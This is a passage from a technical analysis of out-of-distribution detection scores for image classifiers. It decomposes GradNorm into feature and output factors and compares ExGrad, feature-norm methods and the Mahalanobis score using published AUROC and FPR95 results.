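| ExGrad | $2\lVert h\rVert_1 \sum p_k(1-p_k)$ | falls | 92.5 |
| Squared L2 norm, labels drawn from $p$ | $\lVert h\rVert_2^2 \sum p_k(1-p_k)$ | falls | 91.9 |
| GradNorm | $\lVert h\rVert_1 \sum \lvert p_k - 1/C\rvert$ | rises | 90.6 |
| Squared L2 norm, uniform labels | $\lVert h\rVert_2^2 \,(1 - 2/C + \sum p_k^2)$ | rises | 88.7 |
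| L1 norm, uniform labels | $2\lVert h\rVert_1 (1 - 1/C)$ | constant | 85.0 |

The last row is a constant multiple of the feature factor $U$, because averaging $2U(1 - p_k)$ over uniform labels gives $2U(1 - 1/C)$ whatever the prediction is. GradNorm also uses uniform labels, but it averages the gradients before taking the norm, so positive and negative entries cancel and a factor that depends on $p$ remains.

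ExGrad's lead over GradNorm is not large compared with the variation between pairs. The standard deviation across the six pairs is 4.7 points for ExGrad and 9.2 for GradNorm. ExGrad did better on five pairs, by as much as 10.5 points with SVHN as ID and MNIST as OOD. But with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, ExGrad scored 91.9% and GradNorm scored 99.5%.

### An average gradient that is always zero

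Igoe and colleagues also list a score that reverses the order of operations in the Fisher trace. It averages the gradients over labels drawn from $p$ and only then takes the squared norm. That average is zero for every image:

$$\sum_k p_k \nabla \log p_k = \sum_k \nabla p_k = \nabla \sum_k p_k = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Averaging the cross-entropy gradients for the one-class labels, weighted by the predicted probabilities $p$, gives zero. This is because the probabilities always add up to 1, so changing the network's parameters cannot change their sum. Equivalently, averaging the labels with the same weights gives the label $q = p$, so the difference between prediction and label is zero. The result holds for the parameters of every layer, not just the last.

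A score that is zero for every image cannot rank images, so its AUROC is 50%. Igoe and colleagues report 74.1% for the last layer and 72.5% for all layers together. The formula as written cannot produce those figures, so they are not evidence about how well gradients detect OOD images.

### Why ExGrad does badly on ImageNet

On the ImageNet suite, ExGrad's average AUROC was 69.4%, compared with 86.4% for GradNorm. Igoe and colleagues called the reason unclear and suggested that it may have to do with how the sum of variances changes when there are many more classes. But the sum alone, with its sign reversed (a score they call VarSum), had an average AUROC of 79.9%, slightly better than the MSP's 79.2%, so this can't be the whole explanation. Multiplying the sum by $U$ lowers the AUROC.

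If the two factors are in conflict, the damage should be greatest where $U$ separates familiar from unfamiliar images best. Huang and colleagues measured $U$ alone on the same suite with the same kind of network, which makes a rough check possible (AUROC in percent):

| OOD set | $U$ alone | VarSum alone | ExGrad | Loss from multiplying by $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN | 78.7 | 79.0 | 66.6 | 12.4 |
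| iNaturalist | 74.3 | 88.4 | 76.9 | 11.5 |
| Textures | 72.8 | 75.0 | 65.1 | 9.9 |
| Places | 72.8 | 77.1 | 68.9 | 8.2 |

The losses follow the expected order, although $U$ is practically tied on Textures and Places, and four image sets are too few to prove much. The table also shows that the output factor determines most of the ranking and that $U$ makes it worse. ExGrad does best on iNaturalist, where the output factor is strongest, and not on SUN, where $U$ is strongest.

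ExGrad still does well on the small suite despite this conflict. Multiplying by $U$ lowered its results there by only 0.8 points on average, even though $U$ alone had an AUROC of 99.5% with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD. This is probably because ExGrad's output factor varies over a much wider range on small problems. With ten classes, raising the MSP from 0.99 to 0.999 changes GradNorm's output factor by about 1%, from 1.78 to 1.80, but divides ExGrad's by about ten. A twofold difference in $U$ would therefore reverse GradNorm's ordering of two such images but not ExGrad's.

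The predictions are less certain on ImageNet. Liu, Lochman and Zach give a top-1 accuracy of 75.19% for the network that Huang and colleagues used, so it gets about a quarter of familiar images wrong and is presumably uncertain about many others. ExGrad's sum cannot exceed 1, so if a familiar image has a sum of 0.6, no unfamiliar image with half its $U$ can score higher, however uncertain the prediction is. Neither paper reports how widely the sum varies on either suite, so this part of the explanation is an inference.

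A direct test of the conflict would be to reverse the direction of the output factor and see whether the product's performance recovers. Igoe and colleagues multiplied $U$ by VarSum, which rises with confidence, and the average AUROC was only 74.8%. This is weak evidence against the conflict, because the product is within half a point of $U$ alone on each of the four image sets. VarSum equals $\sum_k p_k^2$, which can be anywhere from 0.001 to 1 with 1,000 classes, and by itself it detects better than $U$ does. Multiplying by such a factor should have changed the ranking noticeably, but the reported figures look as if it were almost constant. Dividing $U$ by ExGrad's sum would be a cleaner control, since it keeps both factors and changes only the direction of the second.

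### The KL divergence itself as a score

Instead of differentiating GradNorm's KL divergence, one could use the divergence itself as the score. Written in terms of the logits, it is

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\left(T\log\sum_k e^{f_k/T} - \bar f\right) - \log C$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean logit. The first term in the brackets is the energy score. At $T = 1$, the KL divergence is therefore the energy score minus the mean logit, up to a constant. For the logits (5, 2, 1), the energy score is 5.07 and the mean is 2.67, which gives a divergence of 1.30 after subtracting $\log 3$. Subtracting the mean removes the overall level of the logits, so the divergence, unlike the energy score, stays the same if every logit drops by 3.

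Huang and colleagues compared GradNorm with the KL divergence on the ImageNet suite and found GradNorm significantly better, which they took as evidence that gradient space is superior. But the KL divergence lacks the feature factor $U$ and measures the distance from uniform differently from $V$. Either difference could explain GradNorm's better result, and both $U$ and $V$ can be computed without a gradient.

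The KL divergence depends heavily on how probability is divided among the classes below $1/C$, whereas $V$ does not depend on it. For example, $V$ is 1.44 for both of the four-class predictions (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.97, 0.0298, 0.0001, 0.0001), because the top class is the only one above 1/4. The KL divergence is 2.08 for the first and 4.10 for the second, because it takes the logarithm of every probability and two of them are a hundred times smaller in the second. With 1,000 classes, 999 of the logits in the mean belong to classes that the network did not choose.

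Other work suggests that these unlikely classes mostly add noise. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) introduces LogitGap, a score equal to the largest logit minus the mean of the others. If one logit dominates, the energy score is close to the largest logit, so the KL divergence and LogitGap rank images in nearly the same way. Liang and colleagues found that the smallest logits overlap strongly between ID and OOD images, and they restricted the mean to the largest logits. In tests with CLIP on 100 ImageNet classes, the FPR95 was lowest when they kept between 20% and 50% of the classes and rose when they kept more.

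The supplement to *GEN* (2023) reports a similar pattern for the energy score. Including more logits in the sum made detection worse for most of the six ImageNet classifiers, the exception being ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. *GEN*'s own entropy score uses only the 100 most probable classes for the same reason. The KL divergence gives every logit equal weight in the mean, so it is probably a weak baseline for GradNorm on a 1,000-class problem.

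## The feature factor and why activations are larger on familiar inputs

GradNorm treats a large feature factor $U$ as a sign that an image is familiar. The identity $S = UV/T$ doesn't explain why $U$ would be larger on familiar images, because it holds for any vector $h$. The explanation has to come from training, and it applies to some networks much better than to others.

### Length and direction

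Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, split the logits into two parts. Ignoring the bias,

$$f = W^\top h = \|h\|_2\,(W^\top \hat h)$$

where $\hat h$ is $h$ rescaled to length 1. They interpret $W^\top \hat h$ as the agreement between the features and each class, and the length $\|h\|_2$ as the network's overall confidence.

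Doubling $h$ has the same effect on the softmax as halving the temperature $T$. For example, if doubling $h$ changes the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0), the probabilities change from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.867, 0.117, 0.016). The output factor $V$ then increases by a factor of about 1.6. Since $U$ also doubles, GradNorm increases by a factor of about 3.2. Unlike $T$, which is the same for every image, the length of $h$ varies from image to image.

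The table continues the doubling, with GradNorm relative to its value in the first row.

| Features | Logits | MSP | $V$ | Energy score | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 0.664 | 2.41 | 1.0 |
| $2h$ | (4, 2, 0) | 0.867 | 1.067 | 4.14 | 3.2 |
| $4h$ | (8, 4, 0) | 0.982 | 1.297 | 8.02 | 7.8 |
| $8h$ | (16, 8, 0) | 0.9997 | 1.333 | 16.00 | 16.1 |

Between the last two rows, $U$ still doubles, but the MSP rises by less than two points and $V$ by 3% because the softmax has saturated.

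The energy score also roughly doubles, because it is close to the largest logit, which is the feature vector's length times its agreement with that class's weight vector. So the logits already contain much of the information that $U$ adds to the softmax probabilities.

### Why training lengthens the features

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when a network puts all its probability on the correct class. In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) give the usual explanation for large norms, which is that longer features and longer class weights both sharpen the softmax, so minimizing the loss tends to increase both.

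Whether this holds depends on how the loss changes when $h$ is stretched slightly. Without a bias, the loss changes at the rate $\sum_j p_j f_j - f_y$, where $y$ is the correct class and the sum is the average of the logits weighted by the predicted probabilities. If the network classifies the image correctly, $f_y$ is the largest logit and the average is below it, so stretching lowers the loss. With logits (2, 1, 0), doubling $h$ cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 if the first class is correct, but raises it from 2.41 to 4.14 if the last class is correct.

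Training therefore increases the feature norms of images that the network classifies correctly, which by the end of training is nearly all of the training set. This argument does not cover unfamiliar images, because they never enter the loss. Researchers usually assume that filters trained on familiar patterns respond weakly to anything else, which is plausible but needs evidence.

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, consider the loss-based explanation incomplete. They trained a network with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights. Its feature norms fell during training, yet ID images remained clearly separate from OOD images. This shows that the norm doesn't have to grow for the images to separate, but it doesn't refute the explanation, because shrinking all the weights can lower every norm and still leave a difference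 between images.

### A classifier hidden in the features

Park and colleagues' explanation is that the L1 norm of a layer is approximately the largest logit of another classifier built from the network's weights.

For a given image, a ReLU neuron either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. The part of the network after any hidden layer therefore acts on that image as a single table of effective weights, with one row per class. For the last hidden layer, these are simply the weights $W$. Park and colleagues replace every effective weight with its sign, +1 if it is positive and −1 otherwise. Multiplying the activations by these signs and adding up gives the logits of the hidden classifier:

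$$\psi_k = \sum_i b_{ki} h_i, \qquad b_{ki} \in \{-1, +1\}$$

ReLU activations are never negative, so $\psi_k$ equals the L1 norm minus twice the total activation of the neurons that have a −1 for class $k$. $\psi_k$ therefore never exceeds the norm, and it equals the norm when every active neuron has a positive weight for that class.

The familiar image from the earlier example has $h = (1, 0, 2, 1)$ and $U = 4$. For a class with weights (0.4, −0.3, 0.7, 0.1), the signs are (+, −, +, +), so the hidden logit is $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$, the same as $U$. If the last weight changes from 0.1 to −0.1, the ordinary logit only falls from 1.9 to 1.7, but the hidden logit falls to 2. The hidden classifier can differ a good deal from the real one because it ignores the sizes of the weights.

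Park and colleagues prove that the gap is never larger than

$$\|h\|_1 - \psi_k \;\le\; \|h\|_\infty \,\|\mathrm{sign}(h) - b_k\|_1$$

where an inactive neuron also counts as −1. In the example the gap is 2 and the bound is 4. If the pattern of active and inactive neurons matches the signs for the correct class exactly, the bound is zero and the norm equals the largest hidden logit.

That condition is demanding. The signs at the last hidden layer are the same for every image, so an exact match requires all images of a class to activate the same neurons. Real networks can only approach this. Park and colleagues trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found that the mismatch in signs and the gap both shrank during training, while the hidden classifiers became more accurate and more confident.

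The theorem implies a smaller norm for an OOD image only if the hidden classifier is sufficiently less confident on that image than on the ID images. Park and colleagues take this premise from earlier theory about classifier confidence, which has its own conditions, so whether the premise holds for OOD images remains open.

Their experiments allow a rough check of the approximation. If the norm equalled the largest hidden logit on every image, the two would rank images identically and have the same AUROC. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the hidden classifier's largest logit had an average AUROC of 94.2% and an FPR95 of 36.9%, compared with 92.4% and 43.0% for the norm. These results are similar, but the difference is too large to ignore.

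Park and colleagues use Hölder's inequality to extend the result from L1 to other norms. The inequality limits how far apart two norms of the same vector can be, but the limit is loose for vectors with many entries. With 2,048 features, the L1 norm can be anywhere from 1 to 45 times the L2 norm, so the inequality does not guarantee that the two norms rank images in the same order.

### Five ways to label the same images

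If the norm is a confidence score, we might expect it to depend on what the network learned to classify. Park and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under five labelling schemes. They measured how well the L1 norm of the last hidden layer separated CIFAR-10 images from six OOD datasets, evaluating training images and new CIFAR-10 images separately.

| Labels | Separates OOD from training images | Works on new CIFAR-10 images |
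|---|---|---|
| The true classes | Yes | Yes |
| A separate class for every image | Yes | No |
| A separate class for every image, with altered copies | Yes | Yes |
| One of two classes at random | Yes | No |
| The same class for every image | No | No |

A network can learn random labels only by memorising images, but the norm still separated the memorised images from OOD images. The norm therefore grows when training makes a network tell images apart, even if the labels are meaningless. When the training data had only one class, the network didn't have to tell images apart, and the norm never became useful for detecting OOD images.

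However, random labels did not help with new images. Labels helped there only when the images within a class were related, either because they showed the same kind of object or because they were altered copies of one photograph. This matters for a detector because the familiar images it receives after deployment are always new.

The same experiments linked the norm to the variety of activation patterns. In the four networks that learned to tell images apart, most neurons were active for some ID images and inactive for others, and detection improved during training as this variety grew. In the single-class network, nearly every image activated the same neurons.

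These results come from one small architecture on one data set. They explain why $U$ can detect unfamiliar images without depending on particular classes, but don't show that it does so in larger networks.

### Counting inactive neurons

The L1 norm ignores how many neurons are inactive, because each of them adds zero to the sum. If familiar images deactivate more neurons than unfamiliar ones, as Park and colleagues found, the norm misses part of the difference. They therefore divide it by the number of active neurons, written $\|h\|_0$:

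$$\|h\|_{\text{NAN}} = \frac{\|h\|_1}{\|h\|_0}$$

This negative-aware norm (NAN) is the average activation of the active neurons. In the earlier example, the confident familiar image, (1, 0, 2, 1), and the hesitant one, (1, 1, 1, 1), both have $U = 4$, but their NANs are 1.33 and 1. The unfamiliar image, (0, 2, 0, 0), has a NAN of 2, the highest of the three. So NAN helps only if unfamiliar images activate more neurons than familiar ones, and in this invented example the unfamiliar image activates fewer.

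Whether the correction helps depends on the network. Some of the networks below have a projection head, a small extra network on top of the usual features, and their scores use the head's hidden layer. The numbers are averages, in percent.

| Network | L1 norm, AUROC | NAN, AUROC | L1 norm, FPR95 | NAN, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 40.4 | 38.9 |
| ResNet-18 with projection head, CIFAR-10 | 92.4 | 94.9 | 43.0 | 30.1 |
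| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 87.1 | 86.3 | 44.7 | 46.6 |
| ResNet-50 with projection head, ImageNet-1k | 58.0 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 31.6 |

On an ordinary ResNet-50, the kind of network GradNorm is normally used with, NAN is slightly worse than the plain norm. NAN's large improvement is in the last row, where the plain norm is close to chance. That network was also trained with a different loss, so the projection head may not be the only cause.

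For this network, the size of the activations hardly matters for detection. The reciprocal of the number of active neurons, which ignores activation size, has an average AUROC of 91.5% on the same four image sets, within a point of NAN. A possible reason is that training rescales the head's output to length 1 before computing the loss, so lengthening the features does not lower the loss. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-10 network with a projection head also rescales its output, and its feature norm detects well.

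### Whether the feature factor is a second confidence score

If $U$ approximates the largest logit of a classifier, GradNorm multiplies two scores that measure different kinds of confidence. The theorem does not make the two factors redundant, because $V$ has a maximum and does not depend on the overall level of the logits, whereas $U$ resembles a raw logit, which has no maximum.

$U$, unlike $V$, can be computed for a network that has no classification layer. Park and colleagues applied NAN to such a network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without labels. Its average AUROC was 87.6%, compared with 84.1% for a method that measures the distance to the nearest training images. Computing the MSP or GradNorm for this network would require adding a classifier.

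Other evidence favours the confidence interpretation. NAN does relatively badly on images very unlike the training set, as classifier confidence is known to do. On Textures it had an AUROC of 88.1%, about the same as the energy score's 88.9% on the same network, whereas a method based on distance to clusters of training features reached 97.0%. Park and colleagues attribute this weakness to overconfidence.

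Cook and colleagues found a different link between length and direction. They rescaled features from a CIFAR-10 classifier to length 1, then trained a density model on them to estimate how common a feature vector is among the training images. The model gave higher densities to features that had originally been longer, so length is partly predictable from direction, at least in that network.

This weakens the idea that GradNorm combines two separate sources of evidence. In a network where the theorem holds approximately, $U$ and $V$ provide overlapping information, and $U$ adds the most information when the softmax is saturated.

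### Earlier blocks

If the norm indicates familiarity, we could measure the norm at any layer, and Yu and colleagues found that the last layer can be a poor choice. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, OOD images produced large activations in the last block of layers and small ones in the block before it.

Their score, FeatureNorm, uses feature maps, the grids of activations that each filter produces across an image. For each filter, it sets negative activations to zero, squares the rest, sums them and takes the square root, then averages the results over filters. To choose a block without OOD images, they cut each training image into nine tiles and shuffled them, which destroys the object but keeps the local detail. They then picked the block with the largest average ratio of the original image's norm to the shuffled image's norm.

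The table compares the result with the best of the other detectors they tested, in percent.

| Network | Block chosen | FeatureNorm, FPR95 | Best other detector, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | second to last | 25.7 | 29.1 |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | second to last | 13.5 | 28.7 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | third to last | 39.3 | 46.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | second to last | 35.5 | 31.4 |
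| VGG16, ImageNet | last | 27.6 | 53.5 |
| MobileNetV3, ImageNet | last | 35.6 | 49.4 |

Results varied widely between image sets. With the ResNet-18, FeatureNorm wrongly accepted 7% of house numbers (SVHN), against 30% for the energy score, but 63% of scene photographs from Places, against 44%. Yu and colleagues attribute such differences to image complexity. Plain images such as house numbers produced small norms in every block except the last. Some visually busy OOD images produced larger norms than CIFAR-10 images in the early blocks, which respond mainly to edges, and smaller norms only in later blocks. A small norm can therefore result from a plain image rather than unfamiliar content.

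They blame batch normalisation for the problem in the ResNet's last block. Batch normalisation rescales activations using averages from the training images. A standard ResNet block then adds the rescaled output to the block's input, which can enlarge the activations for OOD images. Reordering the operations inside the ResNet-18's blocks raised the average AUROC from 94.4% to 95.9% and cut FPR95 from 25.7% to 21.0%.

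In another experiment, they kept the direction of the last features but replaced their length with the norm from the selected block, then recomputed the MSP and other scores. For the ResNet-18, the MSP's FPR95 dropped from 50.6% to 35.6% and the energy score's from 29.7% to 17.6%. Both scores also improved on the two other CIFAR-10 networks. Ignoring the bias, the replacement doesn't change any image's predicted class, so the gains come from the norm. Output confidence already depends on the norm of the last features, but in these networks the selected block's norm works better.

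### Transformers and other current networks

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, usually apply LayerNorm just before the classifier. LayerNorm shifts and rescales each feature vector so that its entries have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This gives every vector the same L2 norm, the square root of its number of features, which is about 27.7 for the 768 features of a standard ViT-B/16. *GEODE* (2026), which describes a training method that relies on differences in norm, reports that LayerNorm removes most of these differences. Using features from before the LayerNorm during training did not solve the problem on CIFAR-10, but this was a weak test because the transformer's accuracy was only 74.4%.

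LayerNorm fixes the L2 norm, whereas GradNorm uses L1. Among vectors with the same L2 norm, the L1 norm is larger when the activation is spread more evenly over the features. In a network with LayerNorm, $U$ would therefore measure evenness more than size, and the argument that training lengthens the feature vectors of familiar inputs would no longer apply to it. LayerNorm also multiplies each feature by a learned gain after rescaling, which can restore some variation in length.

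Architecture alone does not determine how the feature norm behaves. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared four ViT-B/16 networks with different training schemes. In three of them, the feature norms varied strongly both between and within classes. Only augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation, produced nearly constant norms. A second network started from the same augreg checkpoint and differed only in its final round of training, yet its norms varied strongly.

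Müller and Hein also found that, across a range of ImageNet networks with and without pretraining on larger collections, natural OOD images tended to have larger feature norms than ImageNet images, often the reverse of what GradNorm assumes. The OOD images came from NINCO, a collection that Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned of ImageNet objects. Noise and other simple synthetic images usually had small norms. If unfamiliar photographs have larger features, multiplying by $U$ makes them look more familiar. Müller and Hein conclude that Park and colleagues' observation does not hold generally, and note that it came mostly from simple networks with very long training. They suggest that scores such as NAN may need special training schemes.

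The same measurements fit the role of image complexity in Yu and colleagues' experiments. A uniform grey image is easy to identify by its small norm because it contains little to activate the network, whereas a sharp photograph of an unknown animal contains much more.

Müller and Hein's main experiments show that feature norms can strongly affect the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class average, allowing for the spread of the training features. In a SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the score rated images with small feature norms as familiar whether they were or not. Halving the length of every OOD feature vector made the detector accept them all, and doubling it made the detector reject them all.

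Rescaling every feature vector to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis score improved detection for 41 of 44 ImageNet networks. It lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. This doesn't prove that the norm holds no useful information. A small norm counts as familiar under the Mahalanobis score but unfamiliar under GradNorm, so a norm that hurts the first could in principle help the second. The NINCO measurements of the norms themselves are more direct evidence against $U$.

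Training matters even within one architecture. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training strategy and four ViT-B/16 networks, using 21 detectors and eight OOD sets. The transformers classified ImageNet more accurately but did not detect OOD images better. The paper concludes that many detectors suit the activations of convolutional networks, especially ResNets, and may not transfer to other architectures.

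## Multiplying the two factors with and without gradients

GradNorm equals $UV/T$, so computing it requires only a forward pass. It is still disputed whether the feature factor $U$ works as well, or better, when multiplied by an output score not derived from a gradient. The evidence comes mostly from two sets of experiments on one ImageNet network and three small classifiers. Newer benchmarks test GradNorm in other settings.

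### What the product adds on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues tested $U$ and $V$ as separate scores on the ImageNet suite with the ResNetv2-101. The first five numeric columns are FPR95 and the last is AUROC, all in percent.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ | 77.84 | 61.90 | 76.42 | 67.84 | 71.00 | 74.65 |
| $V$ | 66.14 | 69.49 | 75.95 | 81.13 | 73.18 | 81.66 |
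| $UV$ | 50.05 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 | 86.31 |

The product beats both factors on every OOD set. Of the two factors, $V$ is better at detecting unfamiliar plants and $U$ is better at detecting textures.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two familiar images have $(U, V)$ values of (10, 1.0) and (5, 1.9), and two unfamiliar images have (9, 0.6) and (3, 1.5). $U$ and $V$ each order three of the four familiar–unfamiliar pairs correctly, so each has an AUROC of 75%. The products are 10 and 9.5 for the familiar images and 5.4 and 4.5 for the unfamiliar ones, so the product has an AUROC of 100%. Each unfamiliar image has a higher value than one of the familiar images on one factor, but the lowest value of all four on the other, which keeps its product low.

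Multiplying the two factors works only if they make mistakes on different images. If both are wrong on the same images, the product is wrong too, and if one factor is close to random, multiplying by it adds noise to the other.

The two factors also differ in that only $V$ has a maximum, which is 1.998 with 1,000 classes. An image can therefore pass a threshold $\gamma$ only if its $U$ is at least $\gamma/1.998$, however confident the prediction, but there is no such minimum for $V$.

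Multiplying the factors improves FPR95 more than AUROC. The product's average FPR95 is 16.3 points below that of $U$, the better factor on that measure, while its AUROC is 4.7 points above that of $V$. FPR95 depends on the familiar images with the lowest scores. For $V$, these are the images that the network classifies with low confidence, which are common on ImageNet. The product probably separates many of them from unfamiliar images because their features are still large.

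Nothing in this depends on the gradient. Any two scores that make different mistakes could gain from multiplication in the same way.

### Other output scores in place of V

Igoe and colleagues tested four output scores on the same suite, each alone and multiplied by $U$. The scores were the MSP, the energy score, $V$, and VarSum, which is the reversed form of ExGrad's output factor. Multiplying $U$ by $V$ gives GradNorm. The figures are average AUROCs in percent.

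| Output score | Alone | Multiplied by $U$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.2 | 82.1 | +2.9 |
| $V$ | 81.6 | 86.4 | +4.8 |
| Energy | 82.7 | 87.9 | +5.2 |
| VarSum | 79.9 | 74.8 | −5.1 |

The energy score multiplied by $U$ beat GradNorm on all four OOD sets, by 1.3 AUROC points on iNaturalist, 2.0 on SUN, 2.3 on Places and 0.6 on Textures. The OOD images in SUN and Places are the most likely to contain ImageNet objects, so the margin on iNaturalist, the cleanest set, is better evidence. The comparison uses only AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the energy product also accepts fewer OOD images at the usual 95% threshold.

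Saturation probably explains part of the advantage. GradNorm ranks confident images almost entirely by $U$, whereas the energy product still uses the agreement between the features and the predicted class. The energy product also counts feature length twice, so doubling a confident image's features roughly doubles its GradNorm score but multiplies its energy product by about four.

Adding a constant to the factor that multiplies $U$ doesn't change how that factor ranks images, but it can change how the product ranks them. If the constant is large, the factor hardly varies in relative terms, and the product ranks images almost by $U$ alone.

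A constant like this in the code could explain why $U$ times VarSum did only about as well as $U$ alone, but this is a guess, since the paper's formula has no such constant.

The energy score has a related weakness, because it shifts with the overall level of the logits and can be negative. For example, it is −1.59 for the logits (−2, −3, −4). Multiplying a negative energy score by a larger $U$ lowers the result, when a larger $U$ should raise it. Negative scores are unlikely with 1,000 classes, since the energy score at $T = 1$ is always at least the mean logit plus 6.9. GradNorm never has this problem because $V$ cannot be negative.

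### The small suite, pair by pair

On the small suite, multiplying $V$ by $U$ usually makes detection worse. $V$ alone has an average AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 90.6% for GradNorm. Igoe and colleagues also report the gradient norm averaged over uniform labels, which is a constant times $U$, so one can compare both factors with their product on each pair.

| Trained on | OOD images | $U$ | $V$ | $UV$ |
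|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 89.6 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 93.9 | 99.0 | 97.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 81.7 | 95.5 | 92.6 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 60.6 | 81.1 | 73.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 88.6 | 92.8 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.5 | 94.8 | 99.5 |

Outside ImageNet, the product never beats the better factor. It falls between the two on five pairs and matches $U$ on the sixth, CIFAR-10 against SVHN. That is the only pair on which $U$ is the better detector, raising the AUROC from 94.8% to 99.5%. On ImageNet, the product beats both factors every time.

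The pattern holds for the other output scores. When the training set was MNIST or SVHN, multiplying by $U$ lowered the AUROC for all four output scores on both OOD sets. When the training set was CIFAR-10, multiplying by $U$ raised the AUROC for all four scores against SVHN, but against MNIST it helped only the energy score, whose AUROC rose from 83.1% to 86.0%, still well below that of $V$ alone.

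Igoe and colleagues suggest that small classifiers give more trustworthy confidence estimates, so the output is enough on easy tasks, while large networks are overconfident and the score also needs information from the features. Their results fit this explanation, but their experiments changed the network, the number of classes and the images all at once.

$V$ leads $U$ by similar margins on the small suite (8.5 points) and ImageNet (7.0 points), so it isn't enough to say that $U$ is a weaker detector on the small suite.

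Part of the answer may be that $V$ varies little among confident predictions with ten classes. $V$ alone can still rank images with such predictions correctly, but its values differ by only about 1%, and ordinary variation in $U$ outweighs those differences in the product.

An ImageNet classifier makes uncertain predictions more often, so $V$ varies more and still influences the product. By this explanation, the product fails on small problems because it gives $U$ too much weight. Raising $V$ to a power above 1 would give it more weight, but choosing the power without OOD examples would require a rule.

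### Which norm of the features

$U$ is the L1 norm of the features because GradNorm takes the L1 norm of the gradient. Without the gradient, there is no reason to prefer the L1 norm. Igoe and colleagues tried twelve exponents for the feature norm, from 0 to infinity, with each of the four output scores, for 48 combinations on the ImageNet suite.

The best combination, the L0.3 norm times the energy score, had an average AUROC of 91.7%, which is 3.8 points above the L1 version and 5.3 above GradNorm. It also beat MOS (90.1%), the detector that Huang and Li proposed for this suite, and MOS needs a specially trained network.

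With a small exponent, the norm is larger when activation is spread over many features. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have an L1 norm of 4, but their L0.3 norms are 4 and about 102. The success of L0.3 therefore suggests that familiar images spread their activation more widely in this network. Park and colleagues found roughly the opposite in their CIFAR-10 networks, where familiar images activated fewer neurons, so the best exponent may not carry over to other networks.

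The sweep also qualifies the earlier finding that L1 is the best norm for the gradient. That finding came from changing the norm over the features and the classes together, while in the sweep, lowering the exponent on the features alone helped with the energy score held fixed.

Igoe and colleagues admit that the result is "not exactly fair" because they scanned the exponents on the benchmark's test images. The 91.7% is the best of 48 results on those images, so it probably overstates what the score would achieve on new OOD sets. They could have chosen the exponent on two of the OOD sets and tested it on the other two. This objection applies less to the 87.9% for the L1 version, which takes the norm from GradNorm and the energy score from earlier work.

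GradNorm had some of the same advantage. Huang and colleagues compared labels, norms, layers and temperatures on the same four OOD sets they used for their main result, and their final settings were the best in each comparison. The benefit is probably modest, because the settings are simple and performance changed fairly little with temperature near the optimum.

### One ImageNet network and six small pairs

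The ImageNet result for the energy product comes from a single ResNetv2-101. Igoe and colleagues ran no significance test, but most of the margins over GradNorm are well above the sampling error of each AUROC, which is roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points with 50,000 ID images and 5,640 to 10,000 OOD images. The choice of network is probably a bigger concern than the choice of images, since a different network could change the margins far more.

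Huang and colleagues found that on a DenseNet-121, GradNorm's average FPR95 was 10.29 points lower than the energy score's, but its AUROC was only 0.8 points higher (88.07% against 87.30%), and the energy score did better on Places. On the ResNetv2-101, the AUROC gap was 3.6 points. They also tested wider versions of the ResNet, and GradNorm's AUROC fell from 84.63% at normal width to 78.89% at three times the width.

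The figure for normal width appears to describe the same network as the headline result of 86.31%, but the two differ by 1.7 points, which the paper does not explain. That difference is larger than the 1.5 points by which the energy product beat GradNorm. Igoe and colleagues computed both scores in one setup, so their comparison is still fair, but a 1.5-point margin could easily change with the details of the setup.

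Results vary more on the small suite. Across its six pairs, the standard deviation is 6.4 points for $V$ and 9.2 for GradNorm, while their averages differ by 2.9 points. $V$ scores higher on five of the six pairs, but if each pair were a coin toss, five or more wins would happen about one time in nine. The pairs are also not independent, because they share three networks. Without the two pairs that combine MNIST with SVHN, which have the same classes, $V$ still scores higher, 95.1% to 93.3%.

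Which output score is better can vary between CIFAR-10 networks. With MNIST as OOD, the energy score was 9.3 points below the MSP in Igoe and colleagues' experiment. On a ResNet-50 that Liang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, it was 1.7 points above the MSP (94.32% against 92.63%). The small suite is good evidence that multiplying by $U$ can hurt, but much weaker evidence about which output score is best on small problems.

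### What the gradient contributed

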